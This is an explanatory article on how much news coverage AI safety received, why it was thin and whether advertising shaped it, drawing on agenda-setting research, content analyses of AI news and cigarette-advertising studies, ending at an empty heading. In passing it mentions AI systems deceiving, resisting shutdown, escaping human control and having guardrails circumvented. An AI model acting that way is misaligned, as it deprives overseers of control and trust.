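# News coverage of AI safety: how much there is, why it has been thin, and what advertising has to do with it

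## How technology issues reach the news and who pays for the news

News coverage of AI safety is reporting by newspapers, broadcasters and news sites on the risk that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, and on efforts to prevent that harm. For years there was little of it compared with coverage of AI products and finance, but in September 2026 there was suddenly a great deal. One explanation for the earlier shortage is how newsrooms choose stories, which depends on what editors count as news, who gives them material and how long readers stay interested. Another is revenue, particularly the possibility that outlets are less critical of technology companies that advertise with them. The two explanations overlap because advertising also pays for reporters. Most of the concepts that help separate them come from research on elections, crime and pollution, and the evidence on advertisers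 comes from older industries such as cigarettes and cars.

### What counts as AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, and it includes policy on these risks. Some people use the phrase only for work on the most extreme dangers, namely losing control of very capable systems and existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). Others include nearly any harm that involves AI, such as biased hiring software, lost jobs and data centres' electricity use.

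Any count of coverage depends on which definition of AI safety is used. Suppose a newspaper prints four stories in a week: layoffs at a call centre that bought a chatbot, a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error, a wave of AI-written phishing e-mails, and a scientist's warning about losing control of future systems. The paper ran one AI safety story under the narrow definition, two or three under the middle one, depending on whether one wrongful arrest is serious enough, and four under the broadest. Coverage share also depends on the comparison set, because it is the number of stories on a subject divided by all stories in some stated set. The same two stories make up a much larger share of the week's AI news than of all the week's news.

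A count of news coverage depends on many choices about which articles to include. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did a content analysis, the systematic coding of news items by people or software, of English-language outlets in six countries. They searched an online news database for January 2022 to October 2024 using 40 keywords, 31 from frequent phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and nine from articles about recorded AI failures. The search returned 921,057 article addresses, of which 178,172 were from sites on a curated list of news sources. They could download only 31,252 of those because the rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls or sign-up walls. A language model classified 20,935 of the downloaded articles as reporting some effect of AI on people or society.

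Allaham and colleagues then sorted the negative effects using a broad taxonomy of AI risks, and the most common category was "socioeconomic and environmental". A researcher using the narrow sense of AI safety would have excluded most of that category and reported a far smaller number from the same articles. The sample also left out paywalled pages, so it probably leans towards outlets that depend on advertising, which makes it harder to use for studying how advertising affects coverage.

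### Agenda-setting, agenda-building and framing

The number of stories matters outside journalism because issues that get more news coverage come to seem more important to the public, an effect called agenda-setting. The classic evidence is a small study of the 1968 American presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, assuming these voters were the most open to campaign news. Each voter named the issues they considered key, regardless of what the candidates were saying.

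Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected political news from the nine outlets that supplied almost all of it to the town: four newspapers from nearby Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They sorted the voters' answers and the news items into 15 categories, and divided the news into major and minor items. A television story counted as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. They then compared how much weight the news and the voters gave each main issue. The correlation was .967 for major items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

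These figures are startling, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The tables list only five substantive issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a close match is much more likely to arise by chance with five items than with fifty. Voters and editors may also have been reacting to the same events, especially the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw conceded that the correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect. To the objection that editors were simply following their readers, they replied that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill. They also checked whether voters merely absorbed the news about their own side. Among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched all political news better than news about the favoured party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

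Ten years later, after many similar studies, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) still described opinion as divided over whether news coverage drove public concern or followed it. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviewed scores of studies and called the evidence mixed but on the whole supportive, often of a causal effect of news on public concern, and especially for issues that most people never experience directly, such as foreign policy. McCombs and Shaw had founded the field, so they were hardly neutral. AI safety in the narrow sense seems to be an issue of this kind, because almost nobody has first-hand experience of an AI system escaping control. If the same pattern holds, news coverage should affect public concern about AI safety more than it affects concern about, say, grocery prices.

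Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. Why AI safety coverage was thin is a question about an earlier step, agenda-building, in which sources, events, institutions and newsrooms determine which issues get covered. The Encyclopedia of Communication Theory (2009) lists "Who Sets the Media's Agenda?" among the more important questions that the Chapel Hill study provoked, but as Weaver and colleagues noted, it has attracted much less research than the effect on the public. Advertisers, if they influence coverage at all, are one of several possible agenda-builders.

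Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue a story stresses, as distinct from whether the issue gets covered at all. Weaver and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Entman's definition, in which a frame promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. A newspaper could report an AI system's misbehaviour in a laboratory test as a software bug, as a step towards losing control, or as a failure of regulation. Each version would add one story to the count, so the count would not show whether an outlet that ran many AI safety stories had framed them all as science fiction.

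Public concern can depend on how stories present an issue as well as on how many stories there are. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, even though crime was falling. Salma Ghanem's work, as reported by Weaver and colleagues, found that public concern tracked newspaper crime coverage over two and a half years (a correlation of .70). It tracked the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person slightly better (.78). Distant gang murders did not worry Texans much. If the same holds for AI, a story about a hacked local hospital may raise public concern more than several stories about hypothetical superintelligence.

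### How an issue gets into the news, and out again

Texans' alarm about crime grew as crime declined. Anthony Downs, an American economist, set out to explain this kind of mismatch in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He argued that public attention to a domestic problem typically rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle.

Downs's cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which the bad condition exists, often at its worst, and alarms some experts but not the public. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events (Downs's example was the urban riots of 1965 to 1967) alarms the public, who also become confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people begin to see what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Downs's example was smog, a good deal of which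 comes from cars that millions of people benefit from driving. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people lose heart, others avoid thinking about the subject because it feels threatening, and the rest get bored. Meanwhile, a newer issue enters the stage of alarmed discovery. The last is a post-problem stage of low attention with occasional revivals. The issue is still better off than it was at the start, because agencies and programmes founded during the excitement usually survive, and attention on average stays above its old level.

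Not every problem follows this course. Downs thought the problems that do tend to share three features: only a minority suffers badly from them, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI safety fits the first feature so far, and it fits the second well, since many people use and profit from AI systems. The third is doubtful, because machines that turn on their makers have long been a popular subject for films and novels. Downs argued mostly from examples, so his cycle is better treated as a pattern to test against the data on AI than as a forecast.

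Coverage of new technologies may follow its own cycle. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* recounts media researcher Felix Simon's 2023 argument that AI coverage follows a "hype cycle". It begins with wild promises, then divides into utopian and dystopian stories. More careful reporting comes only after some months, when interest is cooling. Simon's cycle starts with a promise, while Downs's starts with a hidden harm. If a technology goes through both, its most careful safety coverage could come when the fewest people are reading.

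An issue's move from the pre-problem stage to alarm often depends on a focusing event, a sudden, striking event that pushes the issue onto the news agenda. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did this for reactor safety, which engineers had been arguing about for years. A risk that has so far appeared only in laboratory tests and forecasts has had no such event, however well founded the forecasts are.

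Short of a disaster, a story has to compete on its news values, the criteria journalists use to judge what is worth reporting. In 2001 Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill derived ten such values from the main stories in three British newspapers over a month, and they revisited the list in *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016). A story generally needs at least one of them: powerful people or institutions, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance to the audience, follow-up (a link to something already in the news), or a fit with the newspaper's own agenda. A famous company's launch of a new chatbot has half of these. A technical paper showing that safety tests miss some kinds of failure has bad news and perhaps magnitude, but the reader must follow an argument to see either. Follow-up also makes coverage uneven, because a story is easier to get published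 when its subject is already in the news. The list is less useful for studying neglected subjects, since it is based on stories that newspapers printed and tells us little about those that editors turned down.

The cost of producing a story also affects whether it gets covered. In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy coined the term "information subsidy" for ready-made material, such as a press release or a company report, that lowers this cost. When an AI company launches a model with a blog post, a table of test scores, a demonstration video and an executive free for interviews, a reporter can publish an article within the hour. Harcup and O'Neill cite a supplementary set of "commercial" news values, proposed by Sigurd Allern: sensational stories do well, expensive stories are less likely to appear, and hard-pressed newsrooms readily turn information subsidies into news items.

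AI reporting seems to work this way. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that companies keep generating coverage with new models and features, but that follow-up on whether the products worked and what the trade-offs were is missing. That is one professor's impression, though Simon complained in the same article that reporters accept developers' claims without much scrutiny. Safety organisations can supply subsidies too, and an open letter with famous signatures is an easy story to report. But a company with products to sell has a reason to issue announcements every few weeks, even when nothing relevant to safety has happened.

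### How news outlets earn their money

News outlets sell advertising, subscriptions and single copies, and license their journalism to others. Some also receive grants from foundations or gifts from readers. Licensing now includes "licensing deals" with AI companies, which pay publishers to use their journalism. Philanthropy now pays for some reporters who cover AI. Like advertising, both arrangements give an interested party a financial connection to the newsroom.

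News organizations vary widely in how much of their revenue comes from subscribers and how much from advertisers. In the third quarter of 2026, the New York Times Company took in $768.5 million, including $547.5 million from subscriptions (about 71%) and $142.6 million from advertising (about 19%), according to Press Gazette's *New York Times boosts digital subscribers by 420,000 in three months* (2026). A free daily such as *Metro* in Britain has no subscribers and depends chiefly on advertisers.

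An advertiser's leverage depends on how much of an outlet's revenue comes from advertising. If a group of technology companies that accounted for 5% of the New York Times Company's advertising withdrew, the company would lose a little over $7 million in the quarter, or 0.9% of its revenue. An outlet funded by advertising alone would lose the full 5%, which could easily equal its profit. The *Times* still warned in its quarterly report that some advertisers are sensitive about appearing next to news coverage or certain topics, according to Arab48's *"نيويورك تايمز" تضيف 420 ألف مشترك رقمي* (2026). That warning concerns subject matter, not companies' objections to criticism of themselves.

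### A simple publishing decision

It helps to write an editor's choice down as an inequality. A story runs if

*A* + *R* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *A* is the expected value of the audience that the story attracts, *R* is what it adds to the outlet's reputation, *C* is the cost of reporting it, *L* is the revenue that the outlet would lose if an advertiser took offence, and *p* is the chance of that happening. Editors do not calculate any such thing, and reputation has no price tag. The inequality is useful because it separates the places where money can enter.

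The numbers in this example are invented. A reporter proposes to spend a month finding out whether an AI company skipped its own safety tests. The work would cost $11,000, and the story would bring the outlet an audience worth $9,000 and a gain in reputation worth $6,000. The company buys $200,000 of advertising a year from the outlet. If the editor sees a 1% chance that the company would pull a year's worth, the expected loss is $2,000. The benefits of $15,000 then exceed the total costs of $13,000, and the outlet runs the story. If the editor puts the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $6,000, total costs reach $17,000, and the outlet drops the story. The break-even chance is 2%. The outlet can drop the story without any contact from the company, and the editor's guess may be quite wrong.

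The outlet could also rewrite the same company's launch announcement. That story costs $300, draws an audience worth $3,000, adds nothing to the outlet's reputation and offends no one, for a net gain of $2,700. With unlimited staff, the outlet would run both stories whenever both passed the test, but its staff is limited, so the stories compete for reporters' time. Even with no advertiser involved, the investigation nets $4,000 for $11,000 of work, and the same money would pay for 36 rewrites. An outlet could therefore neglect the investigation without considering its advertisers, so thin coverage alone is not evidence that advertisers played a part.

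### Four routes from advertising to coverage

Advertising could still shape what gets reported in four ways, each of which would affect coverage differently: direct pressure from advertisers, self-censorship, the pursuit of clicks, and its effect on the size of the newsroom.

Direct pressure means that an advertiser asks for a change or threatens to leave, which raises *p*. It should make critical stories about a particular company scarce in the outlets where that company spends heavily, while a rival that buys no advertising there gets the usual treatment. It should also leave traces, such as e-mails, cancelled campaigns and reporters who talk. Keyword blocking is related but impersonal. An advertiser instructs that its online advertisements must not appear beside stories containing listed words, which makes a topic less profitable regardless of which company the story criticises.

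In self-censorship, editors or reporters expect trouble from an advertiser and avoid a story without being asked, as in the invented example. The gap in coverage should look much the same as when an advertiser does ask, but there would be no paper trail, and it could start before anyone has complained. It might also spread from the advertiser to the whole subject, since a cautious editor does not know in advance what will offend. Self-censorship is hard to establish in any single case because an editor who drops a story out of caution leaves the same gap as one who finds it dull, and the cautious editor may not know which was his reason.

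The pursuit of clicks affects the other side of the inequality. Where advertisers pay by the view, a story that draws more readers earns more, so *A* matters more. Harcup and O'Neill cite an analysis of the five largest Dutch newspapers and a study of more than 300 editors in the United States, both of which found that audience clicks affect news selection. A company can't protect itself from this by buying advertisements. If anything, the pursuit of clicks should increase alarming coverage, because people open headlines warning that AI could kill everyone. The effect may not extend to all of AI safety. Harcup and O'Neill also cite a German study which found that online audiences were less interested than journalists in politics and other socially significant stories, so the pursuit of clicks would probably produce many stories about catastrophe but very few about policy matters such as testing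 standards or draft legislation.

Advertising also affects how many reporters an outlet employs. When advertising income falls and nothing replaces it, outlets employ fewer reporters, and those who remain do more stories that are cheap to produce. Porto made this connection when she told Straight Arrow News that news organisations struggle to put resources into deeper reporting, on AI "or anything else", under present economic conditions. If this explanation is right, costly stories should be scarce on every subject and recycled announcements more common, but outlets should not favour advertisers. The remedy would also be the opposite of the one for direct pressure from advertisers, because more advertising would mean more coverage.

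Advertiser influence, in the strict sense, is a change in what an outlet reports caused by its revenue from an advertiser. Only direct pressure and self-censorship fit this definition. The hunt for clicks and the shortage of reporters result from relying on advertising to pay for news, and they would affect coverage even if no advertiser cared what the newspaper printed. Counting AI safety stories cannot show which of these causes is at work. A better test is to compare how one outlet covers a company that advertises with it and a similar company that does not, over the same months. The hunt for clicks and the shortage of reporters should affect stories about both companies about equally, so a difference in coverage would suggest pressure or self-censorship.

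## How much of the news about AI concerns safety

From 2022 to 2024, between one in fifty and one in five English-language news articles about AI touched on safety. Most of that range comes from how safety is defined. The low figure covers only articles that mention human extinction or losing control of AI, while the high figure also includes those that mention faulty software, scams and faked videos. Both figures come from content analyses by the same three researchers. Earlier research on British news outlets found that companies usually prompted the stories about AI.

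### Stories that begin with a company announcement

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, examined how six British outlets covered AI. An industry product or announcement prompted nearly 60% of the articles, and 33% of the sources that reporters cited came from industry.

Most of the sources came from outside industry, but a professor whom a reporter calls about a new voice assistant is still discussing a subject that the company raised. The share of pegs is therefore probably a better measure of who sets the subject than the share of sources. It doesn't measure tone, since a story about a new product leaking private data is also pegged to a product. Even so, 60% is about what one would expect if information subsidies matter.

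The British outlets' emphasis also differed by politics. According to a passage that Allaham and colleagues quote from the study, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, national security and investment, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. The passage does not list losing control of AI among either group's topics.

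Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, summarise other research that similarly found reporters wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or governance. All of this research predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the 60% figure may no longer hold. But it suggests that AI news was already mostly about products before the present boom in AI advertising and licensing deals.

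### The share of AI articles about system failures

The best figures for the ChatGPT period come from the six-country content analysis by Allaham and colleagues, which covered 31,252 AI articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list every negative effect of AI that each article reported, one sentence per effect. The model produced 36,793 sentences from 12,385 articles, about three per article. The researchers checked 50 articles by hand and judged that the model had done the task properly in 48.

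GPT-4o then put each sentence into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On 300 sentences that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It scored 1.00 on the category closest to AI safety, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

The coverage share takes three steps:

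1. Of the 31,252 AI articles, 12,385 reported at least one negative effect, which is 39.6%.
2. Adding up the six countries, 2,366 of those 12,385 articles reported a system failure or limitation, which is 19.1%.
3. Multiplying the two shares gives 7.6%, the same as dividing 2,366 by 31,252.

So roughly one AI article in thirteen mentioned this kind of risk. The table below shows the same calculation for the other categories. The shares overlap because one article can report several kinds of harm.

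| Category of risk | Articles | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4,477 | 36.1% | 14.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4,099 | 33.1% | 13.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 2,494 | 20.1% | 8.0% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 19.1% | 7.6% |
| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 14.9% | 5.9% |
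| Human-computer interaction | 1,150 | 9.3% | 3.7% |

The 7.6% figure is too high if "AI safety" means preventing the loss of control of AI. The category includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones and systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception. But it also includes systems that don't work well, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. An article about a chatbot that gets arithmetic wrong counts as much as one about a system that resists being switched off.

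The share of AI news about system failures is too low a measure of safety coverage for anyone who also counts misuse. The category "malicious actors and misuse" includes AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, along with fraud, disinformation, plagiarism and faked sexual images. We don't know how much the two categories overlap, but we can put limits on their combined share. If every article about system failures also mentioned misuse, the two would cover 4,099 articles, or 13.1% of AI news. If no article mentioned both, they would cover 6,465, or 20.7%. The true figure is somewhere between, and many of these articles concern harms that few people would call serious, such as students cheating on their essays.

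The 7.6% also includes articles about very different problems. In the American part of the sample, left-leaning outlets covered system safety mainly as a problem of weak products, such as ChatGPT guardrails that users could easily get round. Right-leaning outlets focused on systems that might cause mass harm or escape human control.

### Existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same news database, the same months and nearly the same search words as the six-country study, but covered 27 countries. Of the 42,853 AI articles in its sample, 16,312 (38.1%) reported a negative effect, close to the 39.6% in the six-country sample. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both samples draw heavily on the same American and British websites.

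This time Allaham and colleagues first sorted 1,060 of the negative effects by hand. They started from a published list of AI risks drawn from eight government and 16 company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one, along with 15 others, including one for AI governance. The existential category covers extinction, AI systems that work against human interests, and a loss of control that leads to war, so it is a reasonable proxy for AI safety in the narrow sense.

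Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. That is about 1,181 articles, or 2.8% of all 42,853. Risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported harm, and damage to the environment appeared in 1.86%.

Even 2.8% may be a little high. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential effects, but only 75% of the effects it labelled existential really were. It flagged about 48 sentences when there were 38 to find. If the same errors held for whole articles, the corrected share would be about 2.2%. The instructions printed in the researchers' appendix also contain what looks like a copying mistake, because the definition of existential threats concerns unequal access to AI and closely matches the one for ethical problems. Since the model still found nearly all the genuine cases, it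 either never received the wrong definition or relied on the label.

These figures count any article that mentions existential risk, so a profile of a technology executive with one sentence about his fears of extinction counts the same as a 5,000-word investigation. The share of articles mainly about existential risk must be lower, perhaps much lower.

Coverage was fairly similar across regions. Among articles that reported harms, the share covering existential risk was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. Across the whole sample, it was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Allaham and colleagues describe existential risk as a small but not entirely insignificant part of the coverage, and they think journalists cared more about harms that people could already see. They suggest that the ranking of risks was so similar around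 the world either because the technology industry influences coverage or because journalists everywhere share the same idea of what is newsworthy. They did not test either explanation, and the similarity is consistent with both.

### AI policy

Stories about regulation and policy are harder to count. In the hand-sorted sample of 1,060 negative effects, 65 (6.1%) concerned AI governance and 38 (3.6%) concerned existential risk. Reporters seem to have written about weak or missing rules somewhat more often than about existential risk, but the counts are small, and each percentage has a margin of error of more than one percentage point either way.

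Allaham and colleagues didn't extend the governance count to the full sample because GPT-4o was bad at recognising the category. It missed nearly half of the genuine cases, and more than half of the cases it flagged were wrong. The full sample had 47,731 negative effects, and 6.1% of these is about 2,900. If each came from a different article, they would appear in about 7% of the AI articles, which is a rough upper limit.

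That ceiling applies only to policy that an article presents as a problem. A report that a parliament has passed a law on testing AI models may describe no harm, so it would be excluded before the sorting began. In the six-country analysis, "governance failure" is part of the socioeconomic category, along with job losses and energy use, and the published totals don't separate them. Finding out how often newspapers reported on AI bills, standards or safety institutes would require a new count that included articles about policy whether or not they described harm.

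### Caution as a habit of North American newspapers

Readers of American newspapers may find this hard to believe, because those papers' AI coverage often seems gloomy. Piper and Pearman tested that impression with 12,924 articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study came out in October 2026, but the articles date from January 2022 to 9 September 2024. Only 8,924 of them are about AI. The other 4,000 are a comparison set, with 1,000 articles from each region that matched a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were about something else, such as the airline Air India.

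The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the lesson each story seemed to convey, sum it up in a few words, and classify the tone as positive, neutral or negative. For North American stories, these summaries tended to use words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed", while words such as "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common elsewhere.

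About 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But articles on other subjects in the same North American newspapers were more often negative, at 40.8%. Piper and Pearman also found that North American AI articles carried a cautionary moral more often than AI articles elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. This gap shrank to 5.0 points once they allowed for the more negative tone of North American articles. They conclude that much of the caution, though not all of it, reflects a regional habit of negative reporting.

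This reading is sensible, but the comparison has a weakness. According to the instructions printed in the paper, the models were asked how AI comes across in the story, which is an odd question to ask about an article on another subject. If they were asked the same question for both sets, the 40.8% might partly reflect passing remarks about AI instead of the general mood of the news. The comparison articles also aren't a random sample of all news, since each had to contain one of the search terms.

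An article with a cautionary moral is not necessarily about AI safety. The researchers coded 13 words as caution, including "safety", "risk" and "security" but also "fairness", "privacy" and "trust". An article about illustrators who want payment for their work could easily count as cautionary. North American newspapers could therefore print many wary articles about AI while rarely mentioning the chance of losing control of it, which fits the 2.8% figure fairly well.

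### More incidents, but not a larger share

Another way to measure coverage is to count harmful events instead of articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups together those about the same event.

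Because the monitor groups articles by incident, 500 outlets reporting one break-in by an AI system add 500 to an article count but only one to the monitor's count. Ten minor chatbot failures with one article each add ten to both. The monitor therefore shows how many different harms reached the news but gives little indication of how much attention each one got. It is also a poor guide to what journalists neglect, because it omits harms that no outlet reports. The OECD accepts that the incidents it records are probably only a subset of those that occur.

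In January 2026, TIME reported that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue of AI failures and harms that relies heavily on news articles, grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, the year's total had already passed that of 2024. Reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from people misusing AI, and much less from systems escaping control.

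The number of AI incidents detected can rise while their share of all AI events stays flat or falls. Suppose a monitor detects 1,000 AI events a month, of which 100 (10%) are incidents. Three years later, it detects 300 incidents a month. If all AI events have also tripled, to 3,000, the share is still 10%. If they have quadrupled, to 4,000, the share has dropped to 7.5%. Something like the first case appears to have happened in the OECD's monitor, where incidents have increased but their share of all AI events has stayed roughly level. Companies also launched more products, raised more money and signed more contracts, which all count as events.

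The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rose, some fell, and others fluctuated. A theme's share can fall even as the number of incidents grows. If privacy went from 20 incidents out of 100 to 30 out of 300, for example, its share would halve while the number of privacy incidents rose by half.

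### What the samples leave out

Subscription journalism is the most serious gap in the article counts. Paywalls and dead links left Allaham and colleagues with only 17.5% of the articles they had selected for the six-country analysis and 26.2% of those for the 27-country one.

Missing this many articles can easily change the result. In the six-country sample, 7.6% of the AI articles mentioned system failures. The overall share would be 4.6% if the rate among the missing 82.5% was 4%, and 11.2% if it was 12%. Outlets funded by subscriptions can afford specialist reporters, who might write more about safety, but they also sell a lot of business news, which would push the share down.

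The sample does include some paywalled articles, with 366 from the *New York Times* and 503 from the *Washington Post* that reported harm. But *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC together supplied 30% of the American articles that reported harm, so the American figures describe business journalism as much as general news. In smaller countries, one website can determine the result. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the South African ones. Israel had the highest rate of system-safety coverage, at 21.4% of harm-reporting articles, which may reflect one newspaper's interests more than Israeli journalism as a whole.

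Piper and Pearman avoided the paywall problem by using Factiva, a commercial archive that includes subscription newspapers. Their largest North American source is the *Wall Street Journal*, with 1,112 AI articles, followed by the *New York Times* with 721. But they measured morals and tone, not the share of articles about safety, and the researchers who did count safety stories mostly missed the subscription press.

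Search terms also affect the measured share of safety coverage. Allaham and colleagues included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" in their searches, which brought in articles that have little to do with AI and so lowered the safety share. Piper and Pearman's search first returned 48,201 articles, and they kept only the 8,924 that had AI as a central topic, less than a fifth. If Allaham and colleagues had filtered as strictly, their total would have been smaller, but they would also have lost some safety stories that mention AI only in passing.

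All these article counts cover only written news in English. The six-country sample includes the websites of NBC News and CNN, but not their television programmes or any newspaper articles in Hindi or Hebrew. The counts also don't account for an article's length or position on the page. McCombs and Shaw separated major from minor news items in 1968, but later researchers dropped this distinction when they used software to analyse tens of thousands of articles.

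### Sparse compared with what

Whether 2.8% or 7.6% counts as sparse depends on what it is compared with. Compared with all news, AI safety was certainly rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a newspaper publishes 150 stories a day and 2% of them are about AI. At 7.6%, system failures would come up in about one story in 660, or once every four or five days. At 2.8%, existential risk would come up about every twelve days. Nearly every subject looks sparse by this standard, however, and a newspaper that mentioned any other single risk twice a month would hardly seem to be hiding it. All news is still the right comparison for agenda-setting, because AI safety competes for the public's concern with inflation, crime and war, not just with other stories about AI.

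Comparing safety coverage with other AI news is the better way to judge editors' choices, because it leaves aside whether a newsroom is interested in AI at all. About 60% of the AI articles in the six-country sample reported no harm of any kind. Among those that did, socioeconomic and environmental problems came up almost twice as often as system failures, and discrimination came up slightly more often. By this standard, coverage of system failures was modest and that of existential risk was thin. But safety's share of AI news can fall because companies announce more products, even when newspapers print more safety stories.

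People who complain that the media ignore AI safety are usually comparing coverage with experts' level of concern. Allaham and colleagues make one such comparison using the MIT repository, which shows how many of its underlying academic papers mention each risk. Misuse appears in 71% of those papers and ranks third, compared with second in the news. Misinformation appears in 46% and ranks seventh, compared with fifth in the news. They conclude that journalists put more weight than researchers on tangible effects on society and less on technical failures.

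The percentages aren't comparable, because a paper that sets out to classify AI risks will mention most of them, while a news article usually deals with one or two. The rankings show only which risks scholars list, not how much those risks worry them. A survey of experts would measure that worry more directly, but it wouldn't settle how much coverage a given level of worry deserves. If many specialists believe that a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening within decades, one could argue that it belongs on the front page every week because so much is at stake. An editor could reply that the 5% was the same last week and that nothing new has happened. The argument from stakes seems stronger as a claim about what the public needs to know, but newspapers are more likely to follow the editor's reasoning.

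In principle, the fairest way to judge the amount of safety coverage is to compare it with earlier years, because the newspapers and their habits stay roughly the same. But that requires using the same method over a long period, and the published figures measure different things. Brennen and colleagues counted news pegs and sources in 2018, Allaham and colleagues counted mentions of harm from 2022 to 2024, and the incident trackers count events. The number of stories about AI harms very likely rose after 2022, since coverage of AI grew and recorded incidents more than doubled. It is much less certain that safety's share of AI news also rose. The newest article in either sample by Allaham and colleagues dates from October 2024, almost two years before the surge of September 2026, so their percentages describe years when coverage was thin and shouldn't be used for the present.

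## Magazines that carried cigarette and mutual fund advertising

A count of articles cannot show whether advertisers kept a subject out of the news. To test that, researchers need to compare similar outlets that get different amounts of money from an industry with something to lose. American magazines in the second half of the twentieth century came fairly close to allowing this comparison. Some carried many cigarette advertisements and others carried none, and personal finance magazines sold space to the same mutual fund companies whose products they recommended. Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, tested whether cigarette advertising kept magazines from printing articles about smoking's dangers. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, examined whether magazines gave advertisers' funds praise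 they would not otherwise have received.

### Articles on the risks of smoking

Warner and colleagues studied 99 American magazines over 25 years, from 1959 to 1969 and from 1973 to 1986. They estimated how a magazine's chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking in a given year varied with its cigarette advertising. They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, to account for other influences on coverage.

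Magazines without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9% chance of publishing such an article in a given year, compared with 8.3% for magazines that carried them. After adjustment, the odds of an article (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were 27% lower at magazines with cigarette advertisements, an odds ratio of 0.73. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.42 to 1.30. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the comparison doesn't establish that cigarette advertising affected coverage.

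The gap was larger in women's magazines, at 11.7% without cigarette advertisements and 5.0% with them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.13, and its interval, 0.02 to 0.69, excluded 1. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about a third to 98%. The two percentages alone imply an odds ratio of about 0.40, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

Warner and colleagues got clearer results when they measured the share of advertising revenue that came from cigarettes, rather than only whether a magazine carried cigarette advertisements. The simpler measure treats a magazine with one cigarette advertisement a year the same as one that depends on them for revenue. Cigarettes supplied 6% of advertising revenue on average. A magazine at that level was 38% less likely to publish an article on smoking's risks in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising,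 with an interval of 18% to 55%. In women's magazines, each extra percentage point of revenue from cigarettes went with a drop in coverage three times as large as in other magazines.

These figures also limit how much advertising can explain, because even magazines without cigarette advertisements usually went a whole year without an article on the risks of smoking, a leading cause of death. They published none in about 88% of years, compared with about 92% for magazines that carried the advertisements. For women's magazines, the figures were 88% and 95%.

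### Readers as the alternative explanation

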